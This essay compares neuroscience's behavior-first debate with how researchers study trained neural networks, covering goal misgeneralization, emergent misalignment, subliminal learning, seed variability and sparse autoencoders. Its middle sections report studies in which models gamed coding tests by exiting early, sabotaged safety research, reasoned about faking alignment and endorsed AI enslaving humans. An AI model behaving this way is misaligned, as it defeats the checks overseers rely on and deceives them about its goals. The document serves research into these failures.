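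Lillicrap and Kording argue that some skills can be compressed into a few rules and others can't. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out much of what a strong player needs. They expect object recognition to be more like Go because the world is full of facts that can't be derived from simpler ones. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that uses such facts has to store them in its weights, so no short description of the weights can be complete. The objective, the learning rule and the architecture can be described briefly, and a person who understands them can change them to build something new.

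Richards and colleagues (2019) based a framework for systems neuroscience on the same three components. Lillicrap and Kording conclude more bluntly that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. This proposal puts learning first, so it competes with the behavior-first argument as much as with circuit research.

Training code explains networks in general better than it explains any one network, because the code that produces a classifier of cats and dogs would produce a classifier of X-rays if given other pictures. Whatever is particular to the cat classifier comes from the data, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in a way another person would grasp. Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, observe that training specifies the output a network should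 produce but not how it should produce it, so they use trained networks as a source of hypotheses about brain mechanisms. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks whose connections, learning rule and entire training experience are known, and still treats what it would mean to understand them as an open question.

The addition network described earlier also shows that some trained networks have short descriptions. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this when the world a network learns about is simple, as in modular arithmetic. A language model deals with both simple subjects, such as arithmetic, and complex ones, such as balloons, so their argument might hold for some of its abilities but not others.

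### A prediction from the objective

If knowing the training objective is useful, it should let researchers predict behavior they have not yet seen. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made such predictions for language models in *Embers of Autoregression*, following the example of research on animals. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and recover them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. A biologist who knew only how the two species feed could have predicted this result.

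McCoy and colleagues asked what to expect of a neural network trained to predict the next word of Internet text. They predicted that it would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the correct answer was probable text. They also expected the probability of the input to matter, though less. They predicted these effects even for tasks that have one right answer and where probability is irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher.

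They derive the prediction about answers from Bayes' rule. Finding the output that is most probable given the input is equivalent to maximizing

P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model that decodes imperfectly will give some weight to wrong sentences. Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for the correct but odd sentence and 0.01 for a wrong but ordinary one, and that the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times more probable as English. The ratio of the products is then 0.9 to 10, so the model gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues' analysis is at Marr's top level, and they do not claim that models carry out this calculation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also presents the analysis as top-level.

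To test the predictions, researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure could solve. They took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length to make a second set, and then shuffled the words to make a third. A sentence about people building a bridge became one about dogs climbing a jungle, and then a jumble of the same words. They also compared common and rare versions of a task. For example, rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places and that people use online to hide spoilers, is about 60 times more common in Internet text than rot-2, which shifts each letter by two.

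Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The individual errors also fit this explanation. In one sentence, GPT-4 decoded "Annathon" as "Annabeth", replacing an unfamiliar name with a familiar one, and "our Copyright Users" as "our Prophetic Users". Poor spelling can't explain these errors, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

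This is a success, although some of it depends more on the data than on the objective. Almost any system that learns from examples will do better on tasks it has seen more often, whatever loss it minimizes. The effect of the answer's probability is more specific to a model trained to produce likely text. McCoy and colleagues also left out the later stages of training, which they assumed would shape the model less because they were much shorter.

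Reasoning models make that assumption more doubtful. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated many of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. o1 did substantially better than earlier models, but its errors followed the same pattern. Both GPT-4 and o1 are now old, and a newer model that writes and runs a short decoding program would avoid the problem for ciphers. It might still favor familiar answers on tasks where no program can find the right one.

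The study supports part of the behavior-first argument and makes another part unnecessary. McCoy and colleagues worked from the top level down, as Marr recommended, but they could look up how the models had been trained instead of inferring the top level from behavior. They then tested the prediction with behavioral experiments, which were informative because the researchers had used a hypothesis about training to choose which sentences to try. The study does not show how GPT-4 decodes a cipher when it succeeds.

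### The coin at the end of the level

Two systems can satisfy the same objective on every training example and still learn different things. Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

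Consider two policies, or rules for choosing moves. Policy A heads for the coin. Policy B heads for the right end of the level. Write J(A) and J(B) for the average reward each earns, with 1 for every coin:

- Coin always at the right end: J(A) = J(B) = 1
- Coin moved elsewhere: J(A) = 1, while J(B) falls to the share of levels where the agent happens to run into the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. Seeking the coin and running to the end therefore earned the same reward, so training could not distinguish the two policies. The reward function specified only the coin, but reading its code would not reveal which policy an agent had learned. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided obstacles skillfully, so they had not lost their abilities. Placing the coin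 at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

A behavioral experiment separated the policies, but someone had to think of policy B first. Knowing the training data helps with this, because a researcher can list everything that coincided with the reward in training and test each item separately. Biologists can't do this for an animal, because nobody recorded what coincided with survival among its ancestors. The list is short for CoinRun but would be too long to complete for a language model, which is one reason researchers also examine models' internals for hidden objectives.

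The same network can even use two solutions at different times. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, long afterward, abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. The network answers the training examples correctly both before and after the change, so its success on them does not show which solution it is using. Its internal complexity usually falls during the change, so researchers who can look inside the network may have evidence that the training score does not provide.

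### A cat with an elephant's skin

The same problem appeared earlier in image classifiers. They are trained to produce the label a person gave each photograph, and people mostly name objects by their shape. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, altered pictures so that shape and texture conflicted, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, chose it 22% of the time. In ordinary photographs, cats have both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a network that relied on fur still labeled them correctly.

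Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture with the same objective on pictures whose textures they had replaced with those of paintings. This network chose the shape 81% of the time. He and colleagues also cite later work that traced the bias to training data rather than architecture.

Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute this diagnosis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that forcing a network to choose between conflicting cues gives a misleading picture of what it normally uses. They instead removed shape, texture or color from images one at a time and measured how much performance fell. Their results suggest that the networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and not on texture. On either account, the training objective did not determine what the networks learned. But if Burgert and colleagues are right, the best-known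 description of what the networks learned resulted partly from the unusual test images.

### Insecure code, owls and tests that always pass

Three findings from 2025 show how far the effects of training can spread in language models. Each starts with an ordinary objective and training data that a developer could have inspected.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. Nothing in the data was about ethics or AI. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time to a set of open questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. In the most informative control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for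 a class on computer security. The model trained on those examples did not become misaligned, so the code alone was not responsible. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models.

The coin example suggests why this can happen. "Write insecure code" and "be malicious" both lead to a low loss on this data, so low loss alone doesn't explain why training would favor the broader one. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model could learn to give bad advice in one field only, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers elsewhere. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which achieved a lower loss for a weight change of the same size. This preference comes from the model's existing weights and the way training searches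 for better ones, and is not part of the written objective.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined the existing weights more directly and found a feature that was most active on the words of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Looking inside the model explained the misalignment more fully than the training objective could, but the researchers knew where to look because Betley and colleagues had already found the behavior.

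In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of these sequences. The original model named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time, while the copy trained on the numbers did so more than 60% of the time. Misalignment was also passed on through numbers. A model trained on numbers from a misaligned model gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, even though Cloud and colleagues had also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

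A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let teacher and student start from the same weights θ, and let the teacher's love of owls be a small change Δ to them. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that says how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

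Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The calculation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, and the effect mostly disappeared when they came from different base models. Someone who had read every training example and knew the exact loss could not have predicted the result without knowing where the numbers came from.

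It is less clear how easily subliminal learning happens outside the laboratory. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that it depends on a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it.

The third finding is that a model rewarded for cheating on its training tasks can become misaligned in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained a model on real coding tasks from Anthropic whose tests it could cheat, for example by making the program exit early in a way that the test counted as a success. They had also given the model documents describing such cheats, so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them unaided. After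 the model learned to cheat, they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. It also reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its answers to a simple question about its goals.

The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The two models had the same reward function and tasks and earned nearly the same reward, yet they acquired different dispositions. This is stronger evidence than the coin example because the researchers produced both outcomes with one reward function. In the coin example, the two policies were only possibilities that training had failed to distinguish.

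### Natural behavior in models that did not evolve

The remaining premise is that researchers should study behavior that is natural to the system. Krakauer and colleagues define behavior strictly, as an adaptive pattern of activity that enhances fitness. Rodents, for example, run for cover when a hawk dives at them but ignore birds of similar size that fly straight over, so a laboratory that showed them arbitrary moving shapes might miss the behavior. By this definition, a language model has no behavior because it has no fitness. Applying the premise to AI therefore requires a substitute for evolution.

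Training is the obvious counterpart to natural selection, since it keeps the changes to the weights that reduce the loss, somewhat as selection keeps traits that help an animal reproduce. On this view, a model's habitat is its training data, so researchers can measure what is natural for it. McCoy and colleagues could estimate how often a cipher appears on the Internet, while a biologist can only guess how often an animal's ancestors met a given predator. But a current model has had several habitats in turn: first web pages, then people's preferences, then tasks with automatic tests. These habitats may favor different behavior in the same situation.

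He and colleagues acknowledge that natural behavior is hard to define for artificial networks and suggest looking at deployment instead. Researchers could analyze how a model behaves on the inputs it receives in practice and choose the most common patterns to explain, such as the kinds of false statement that users encounter most often. This would keep them from studying only what they happen to find interesting. But deployment data don't exist before release, when the developer most needs to know how a model will act.

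He and colleagues also adapt the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about animal behavior. For a model, how a behavior develops is a question about its training, and how it evolved is a question about the incentives, including market forces, that shaped the dominant kinds of model. The answers can differ. For example, a habit of flattering users might raise a reward model's score, sell subscriptions, or both, but neither effect would make the flattery useful to the user.

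Many of the behaviors that worry people serve no function. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, it said that AI should enslave humans, though nobody had rewarded it for saying so and saying so did nothing to lower the training loss. Biologists know that traits can be by-products of selection for something else, and McCoy and colleagues cite the classic warning against explaining every trait by its purpose. A neuroscientist studying what a circuit is for can reasonably set such by-products aside, but an AI developer can't, because a harmful by-product does the same damage as a behavior that training selected.

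Unnatural tests are often the most informative for an artificial network. In ordinary levels of CoinRun, an agent that pursues the coin behaves the same as one that heads for the right-hand wall, and the two can be distinguished only in a level unlike any in training. McCoy and colleagues chose improbable sentences for the same reason. Even so, the dispute over texture shows that Krakauer and colleagues' warning about artificial stimuli applies to networks too.

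Researchers who put animals in artificial situations can check whether the animals respond as they would in natural ones. Zebrafish larvae turn both eyes inward only when they hunt, so experimenters who show them virtual prey can tell from their eyes whether they are hunting. Researchers who test language models need a similar sign, because a model that recognizes a test may act differently in it, but neither the training objective nor the training data provides one.

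## Identical copies and retrained models

After an agent runs past the coin in one altered level of CoinRun, researchers can restore its exact starting state before the next level. They can't do this with a rat, which remembers the last maze. But "repeating an experiment" on an artificial network can mean running the same weights again, giving the weights to another laboratory, or training a new network using the same procedure. Each tests something different, and only retraining gives direct evidence about degeneracy, in which different mechanisms produce the same behavior.

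### Rerunning, sharing and retraining

If a researcher runs the same weights on the same prompt twice, she gets the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, but she can switch this off by always taking the most probable word. Rerunning the model removes the noise and fatigue on Olah's list, and also learning during the experiment. Any of these could explain why an animal's response changed from one day to the next.

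Sharing the weights removes variation between individuals. It also prevents the losses that *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes in brain research, where probes have to come out, animals die, and neurons change. Olah could recognize by eye which InceptionV1 neurons a colleague at another institution had used to make an image. If two laboratories disagree about one of these neurons, the cause can't be that they studied different animals. However, a thousand laboratories that study one network still have a sample of one, and if they all use the same flawed method, they will all make the same mistake.

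To find out whether a result holds for more than one network, researchers have to train others. They keep the architecture, data and settings the same but change the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. This is like studying another animal of the same species, except that the two networks have had almost exactly the same experience.

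Training twice from the same seed can produce different networks. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes networks of about 12,000 parameters that learn modular addition. For some seeds, changing the order of the arithmetic or the device changed whether the network ever began to answer new sums correctly, but there was no detectable change in the average share of networks that did so. Making an exact copy therefore requires the weights, because repeating the training may produce a different network.

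### Owls, gerbils and lobster stomachs

Barn owls and gerbils locate sounds by different algorithms, which Krakauer and colleagues cite as a case of degeneracy. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a millisecond before the right. In a barn owl's brainstem, nerve fibers of different lengths delay the two signals, and each neuron in a row fires most when both signals reach it together. The position of the most active neuron indicates where the sound came from. Gerbils appear to have no such row. On the usual account, neurons on each side of their brainstem respond broadly to sounds from the opposite side, and the balance between the two sides indicates the direction.

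A researcher who had mapped the owl's circuit and applied it to the gerbil would have had the wrong theory. But the case favors behavioral work less clearly than it may seem to. The psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed the owl's scheme on theoretical grounds in 1948, long before anyone found it in an owl, which is a success for the top-down approach. Many researchers then expected mammals to use the same scheme, and recordings from neurons cast doubt on this.

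The other standard case is a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that produces it, varying the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells. Very different combinations could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms. This degeneracy is milder than the owl's and the gerbil's, because the model circuits have the same cells in the same arrangement and arguably work in the same way with different numbers. But it can still mislead an experimenter who averages measurements from several animals. If the rhythm requires one connection to be strong and another weak, or the reverse, the average could describe a circuit that doesn't work.

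Networks trained from different seeds end up with different weights. An explanation of one may well apply to the rest if they differ only as crustacean stomach circuits do, which produce similar rhythms with different connection strengths. It won't apply if the networks do the same task by different mechanisms, as owls and gerbils do when they locate sounds.

### The clock and the pizza

The addition network described earlier places numbers on a dial and adds their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and reports that very similar networks use a different one. The paper's networks added modulo 59, but an ordinary clock face with 12 written as 0 is enough to show how the second algorithm works.

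The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. For 1 and 3, this midpoint lies in the direction of 2. For 0 and 4, it lies in the same direction but nearer the center, and for 6 and 10, it lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line that runs from 2 through the center to 8. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

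The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The network compensates by arranging the numbers around several circles in different orders, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%. With three circles it was 91%, and the complete network was 100% accurate.

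A clock network made no mistakes either, so nobody could tell the two apart from their answers. The scores behind the answers are more informative. With w as before, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores for each circle:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm gives the correct answer the same score for every pair of numbers. In the pizza algorithm, the extra factor lowers that score as the two numbers get closer to being opposite each other on the circle, and the score is zero for opposite pairs such as 1 and 7 on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in one network's scores but not in the other's.

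This result supports both sides of the dispute. Two networks with perfect answers seemed to use different algorithms, as the premise about degeneracy predicts, and a behavioral study that recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed the difference. But a finer behavioral measure revealed it, much as reaction times help psychologists separate theories that predict the same answers. This supports the demand for detailed behavioral work more strongly than anything in the earlier analysis of the addition network.

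The networks also varied beyond the two named algorithms. Which of the two appeared depended on the network's width and on how much its attention could vary with the input. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left largely unexplained.

### One algorithm after all?

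In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are the same. They downloaded the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and studied the neurons in groups that shared a frequency. In both networks, the combined activity of each group formed the same flat disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of its variation. The neurons of the supposed clock network also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, a pattern that was meant to identify a pizza.

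Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks from different seeds and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. By this measure the two designs were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. If they are right, the best-known explanation of a trained network is partly wrong about how the network gets from input to output.

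A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, produced the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place both shapes in the same family because the disc is a flattened doughnut. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by several of the same researchers, describes more abstractly what the networks share. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a scattered set of numbers, for example roughly every fourth one, and only the correct answer belongs to all the sets. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine a whole number below 12.

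Whether these networks count as degenerate depends on how abstractly one describes them. All of them fit the description "adds correctly", though no two have the same weights. The claim that they share an algorithm is informative only if it means more than that they all add correctly, and if it could turn out to be false. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues meet this condition because they derived which shapes should appear and then checked for them in many networks. Their work covers only modular addition, and its mathematical part assumes that each neuron responds in a particular simple way.

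Comparing the insides of many retrained networks settled the matter, as far as it is settled. Studying a single circuit closely, or looking only at the networks' answers, would not have been enough. Biologists can't make a similar comparison, because they can't raise hundreds of owls with identical lives and record every neuron in each.

### What recurs from seed to seed

Language models have no such tidy algorithm to compare, and researchers have instead measured how much of a model reappears when they train it again. Even its behavior reappears only in part. The team behind *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, the models had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, apart from two of the largest, whose loss had jumped suddenly during training. But they often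 disagreed about individual questions. The usual measure of agreement is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and by the end of training it was about 0.5. On questions with four options, where chance agreement would be about 25%, this means that two models gave the same answer roughly 62% of the time.

Two models with equal scores can behave quite differently. If one circuit is at best one example of how brains produce a behavior, then one model's behavioral profile is at best one example of what its training recipe produces. These models are small and rather inaccurate, though, and better ones may behave more alike.

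Individual neurons vary much more. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five models trained from different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that was consistently active on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training, that more than 80% remain universal at later stages, and that ablating them makes the models' predictions significantly worse.

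Attention heads fall in between. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained most of their 26 model designs 50 times each. They matched each head in one model to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each retrained model, then averaged the similarity across those models. In one eight-layer design, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.7 in the fifth. Longer prompts lowered it further.

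In the deeper layers, the heads that did not recur tended to matter more to the output than others in the same layer, so researchers can't dismiss them as noise. The residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, was much more stable than the heads. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, also made heads recur more reliably. Developers could therefore choose settings that make a model's internals more predictable, an option that people who study brains don't have.

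Several results suggest that what a circuit does is more stable than the parts that do it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked the circuit that identifies the indirect object and found that its algorithm stayed the same while individual components changed during training, sometimes late. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that turns small transformers into short programs. Applied to ten networks trained for each task, the method sometimes recovered the same program from two networks whose circuits differed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the large-scale organization of a small language model recurred across four random seeds, with unexplained differences in detail.

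Hu and colleagues propose using recurrence across seeds as a test. If a component does not recur from seed to seed, the explanation may belong at a higher level, where something does recur. This is good advice for anyone who wants general principles, but a developer also needs the details specific to her own model. She should not assume that a circuit found in a research copy, trained from another seed, exists in the model she is about to release.

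Retraining is also much more expensive than rerunning. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they could not afford to train larger models, and the only larger set they mention, ten models of 7 billion parameters, is not public. Nobody outside the largest developers could train a frontier model a second time, so what is known about consistency across seeds comes from small models.

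### When the measuring tool has a seed too

Many of the features researchers report come from sparse autoencoders, which are themselves small trained networks. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each input. Researchers can train several autoencoders on the same language model, changing only the random seed. If the directions depended only on the language model, every run should find the same ones.

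Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a different random seed does not reproduce all of its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared with both seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. The overlap depends heavily on dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features had a match in a second run with a dictionary of 512 entries, but only 55% did with 32,768.

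Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred across runs. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The average recurrence rate was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

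Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features barely affected the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases or meanings.

Unstable features can differ between autoencoders yet describe the same region of activation space. Suppose one autoencoder describes a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbor in the other set, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of the features match. Yet both sets can describe any point in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable features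 from different runs lay in much the same region of activation space. That region is a property of the model, though the particular directions each autoencoder finds within it are partly arbitrary.

A plausible label does not show whether a feature belongs to the model or is an artifact of the autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights still produced features that seemed interpretable. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests a stricter test, in which researchers ablate each feature in a matched pair and check that the effect on the output is the same. Retraining the autoencoder takes little compute compared with retraining the model, so researchers have little excuse for reporting a feature from a single run.

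### Many explanations of one network

Checking an explanation's intermediate steps against the network's activations should rule out most competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many would remain. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

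They deleted neurons and connections in every combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right outputs perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that agreed with its activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of six neurons. Starting from the algorithm did not narrow the explanations down much. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly under intervention, with 159 ways of assigning their steps to neurons.

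The number of interpretations grew quickly with network size. The median was 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 for those with five. None of the networks had only one. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the tests. A circuit that works after everything else has been deleted can do the task alone, but the intact network may not depend on it. A task with only four input combinations also provides few chances to detect that a neuron's label is wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, which suggests that richer tasks constrain explanations more. They add that language models may have less of this problem, but that someone would have to show this.

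Careful study of behavior cannot narrow down these explanations, because they all predict the same outputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter internal criteria, such as requiring an explanation to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations if each predicts and controls the network well, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics. That would suit a developer only if the explanations agree about the cases she cares about. If they disagree about what the model will do after some intervention, she can try the intervention and discard the explanations that predicted the wrong result.

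### Ten thousand first encounters

So far copying has mostly helped researchers who look inside networks, but it is just as useful for studying behavior. A rat is new to a maze only on its first run, but researchers can give a model the same prompt 10,000 times and it will be new each time, because every run starts from the same weights with no memory of the others.

Suppose a model lies in 2% of its responses to a certain request. After n independent trials, the standard error of a measured rate p is

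√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the model lies in 2% of 10,000 trials, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or about 0.14 percentage points, so the researcher can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 1.7% and 2.3%. With 100 trials, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and she would have a 13% chance of seeing no lies at all. She can also reword the request and run another 10,000 trials. If the rate rises from 2% to 3%, the difference is more than four times its standard error.

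Copying also lets a researcher restart a response partway through. She could save the text after each sentence and generate 1,000 continuations from every point. If few of the continuations that start before the third sentence end in a lie, but most of those that start after it do, she knows where in the response to look for the mechanism. To do the same, a neuroscientist would have to return an animal's brain to its state just before a decision.

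These possibilities weaken one argument for starting with circuits, that they are much easier to study in a network than in a brain. Behavior is also easier to study in a network, so a developer can't justify skipping the behavioral work by saying it takes years of fieldwork.

However, the formula measures only uncertainty from chance, and it assumes independent trials. Running each of 100 prompts 100 times may not give 10,000 independent trials. If the model always lies on two of the prompts and never on the others, the overall rate is 2%, but the standard error of that rate as an estimate for new prompts of the same kind is 1.4 percentage points, the same as for 100 independent trials. More runs of the same prompts would not reduce it.

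A large number of trials can also miss very rare behavior. If none of 10,000 trials produces a lie, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 lies in a million conversations. A backdoor will show up only if one of the prompts contains its trigger.

Precise rates also don't identify a mechanism, as the addition networks show, or predict what a model trained from another seed will do. If a model recognizes that it is being tested and acts differently, all 10,000 trials will be biased in the same direction.

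## Which neuroscientists' replies hold for artificial networks

Most critics' replies to the behavior-first argument assume facts about brains. Some rely, for example, on cell types or on parts that related species inherited from a common ancestor. A transformer has neither in the usual sense, so a reply that succeeds against Krakauer and colleagues in neuroscience may fail in AI research. Other replies may be stronger in AI research if their main weakness was that neuroscientists could not observe or control enough of the brain.

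### Fifty years of theta rhythm

In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, Buzsáki (2020) objects to the terms that behavioral research starts with. People used words such as attention, imagination and volition long before anyone studied the brain, so there is little guarantee that each one corresponds to a distinct mechanism. He would start from measured brain activity and derive the vocabulary of behavior from it.

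Buzsáki's main example is theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus. His mentor Endre Grastyán, working with cats, linked it to the orienting response, turning toward something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf, working with rats, linked it to voluntary movement. When Buzsáki and others looked for theta in animals that were not moving, critics answered that the animals were "planning" to move. Nobody could explain planning in terms of neurons, so the argument could not be settled. After 50 years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had no agreed term for what theta accompanies. *Refocusing neuroscience* raises a similar doubt about the chapter titles of a standard textbook, which include attention, memory and language.

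In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) reply that this is a complaint about everyday words, and that psychologists have since broken many of these down into more specific terms. Researchers who study speech look in the brain for phonemes, syllables and other small units rather than for "language" as a whole. Evidence for these units comes from comparisons between languages, children learning to talk and brain injuries, and researchers have also found some of the units in brain recordings. If that is right, better behavioral research may be the way to fix bad terms.

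### Human words for models

Words borrowed from human psychology can mislead even when applied to other mammals, and the problem is in one way worse for AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?* asks whether a test of attention in mice measures human attention or only what a cognitive researcher would call vigilance. Mice and people at least have a common ancestor and similar brains, but nobody can appeal to shared biology to justify calling a language model greedy or deceptive. Models also write fluently about plans and intentions, unlike the rats Vanderwolf studied, and this makes the human words seem to fit.

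"Attention" is a borrowed word in AI. In a transformer, it names an exact operation in which a head computes weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from different positions in the text. The term is harmless when it means only that, but a high attention weight does not by itself show that the model is concentrating on a word as a person would.

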